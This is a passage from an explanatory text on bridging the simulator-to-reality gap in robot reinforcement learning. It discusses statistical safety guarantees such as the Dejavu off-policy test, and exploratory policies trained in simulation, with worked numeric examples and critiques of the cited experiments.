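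They tested this on a small wheeled robot that had to reach a target without hitting obstacles. A controller from their earlier method, which ignored randomness, collided in 44 of 1,000 runs. The new one had no collisions in 1,000 runs, with a stated confidence of 95.95%. But the realistic system was a physics simulator, and they leave measurements on real robots to future work. The guarantee also covers only the average path, although every run succeeded here.

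The stated confidence also appears too high. The proof bounds the probability of a sampling error at each state-input pair separately, but the certificate has to hold at all pairs at once. For one of the robot's coordinates, the bound is 0.28% per pair. The robot has 441 possible inputs, so the bounds for a single state already add up to more than 1. A valid certificate would need many more runs or a sharper inequality.

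Tangri and Calliess give a guarantee that doesn't depend on the simulator's accuracy. Their method, Dejavu, assumes that a safe policy is running on the real system. The designer trains a candidate policy in the simulator and wants to replace the running policy only if the candidate's expected cost, such as its discounted number of safety violations, is below a limit. Dejavu tests the candidate on recordings of the running policy before the candidate acts on the real system.

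The test reweights the recordings. If the candidate takes an action with probability 0.3 and the running policy with 0.2, the costs from that step onwards are multiplied by 1.5. The weights multiply along a run, so they can become very large. If the candidate were 10% more likely to take every recorded action, the weight after 50 steps would be about 117. The designer therefore trains the candidate with a penalty for moving far from the running policy. This method can't test actions that the running policy never takes.

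The test uses the weighted costs to compute an upper confidence limit that stays valid however often the designer checks it. The designer can therefore stop collecting data as soon as the limit is low enough, whereas the Hoeffding count holds only for a number of trials fixed in advance. Dejavu divides a fixed error probability among all the tests to cover an unlimited series of replacements. In the experiments, the probability that any deployed policy ever exceeded the cost limit was at most 10%.

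The simulator affects only how much real data a test needs, which depends on the slack, roughly the distance between the cost limit and the candidate's true cost. Suppose the limit is 10 and training stops when the simulated cost is 8. If the simulator is right, the slack is 2. If the true cost is 9.5, the slack is 0.5, and the bound on the number of real runs is roughly 4 to 16 times larger. If the true cost is 10.5, the candidate can pass only through a statistical error, which the test level makes unlikely. Only a simulator that understates costs increases the amount of data needed. One that overstates them leaves more slack, but training may give up reward to avoid costs that don't exist.

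The slack is at least the margin between the real and simulated cost limits minus the simulation lemma's bound. If that bound is vacuous, the designer can't predict how long the test will take, but the safety guarantee still holds. The test can also certify a minimum return, though it doesn't bound the policy loss. If the cost in Example A is 1 minus the reward, a cost limit of 30 is the same as a minimum value of 70.

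Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on two robot tasks and a grid world, each with a deliberately optimistic simulator. Over 20 repetitions, it stayed within its safety guarantee and earned more reward than the other safe methods. A method that learned directly on the target system earned the most reward but often deployed policies above the cost limit. The target systems were also simulations, and Dejavu had a budget of 10 million steps on each robot task. It also assumes that the real dynamics don't change over time, but wear on a robot would change them.

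### When the bound is vacuous

A simulator that is too inaccurate for choosing a good policy may still help decide what to try in reality. In *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues (2024) train a set of exploratory policies in the simulator, run them on the real system with some random actions added, and learn the final policy from the real data. They argue that reaching an informative situation usually takes less precision than solving the task. For example, a robot needs less precision to touch an object than to place it exactly.

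The overlap argument shows why this can work. Suppose an informative state is 20 steps away, and the robot reaches it only by choosing correctly between two actions at every step. Random actions succeed about once in a million attempts. If a policy trained in the simulator always reaches the state there, and the simulator's ε_P is 0.05, the policy reaches the state in reality with probability at least 0.95²⁰, or 36%. It therefore needs at most about three attempts on average. With the same ε_P, the policy loss bound in Example A is vacuous.

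A small amount of real data can be enough to reveal a simulator's error. The slip simulator gave the brisk gait a false 1% chance of slipping at each step, so the policy trained in it chose the shuffle and lost 49 points. An exploratory policy would try the brisk gait on the real robot. If the 1% chance were real, the robot would have a less than 5% chance of walking 300 steps without slipping. A single 300-step run without a slip would therefore be good evidence that the simulator was wrong, and the designer could switch to the better gait.

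Wagenmaker and colleagues prove a general version for environments where a limited number of features determines the transition probabilities. Copying the simulator's best policy to reality can leave a loss proportional to the simulator's error, and exploring randomly in reality can take exponentially many trials. Using exploratory policies from the simulator takes only polynomially many real trials and can leave a much smaller loss than copying the best policy.

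The proof assumes that some policy can reach every feature in the simulator, and that the functions used to estimate values can represent the result of every Bellman update. It also assumes that the real and simulated environments have the same states and rewards. These conditions are hard to check for a physical robot. If the simulator leaves out something that matters, such as the battery, training in it won't teach exploratory policies to explore the effects of what is missing.

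The researchers also tested the approach on a real robot arm that had to push a puck. The policy copied from the simulator failed in all six trials, and the one learned after simulator-guided exploration succeeded in all six. This is enough to show that the second policy is better, but the 95% confidence interval for its success rate extends down to 54%. The method also requires the real robot to try unfamiliar behaviour. Designers who can't risk that are limited to tests like Dejavu, which use only recordings of the trusted policy.
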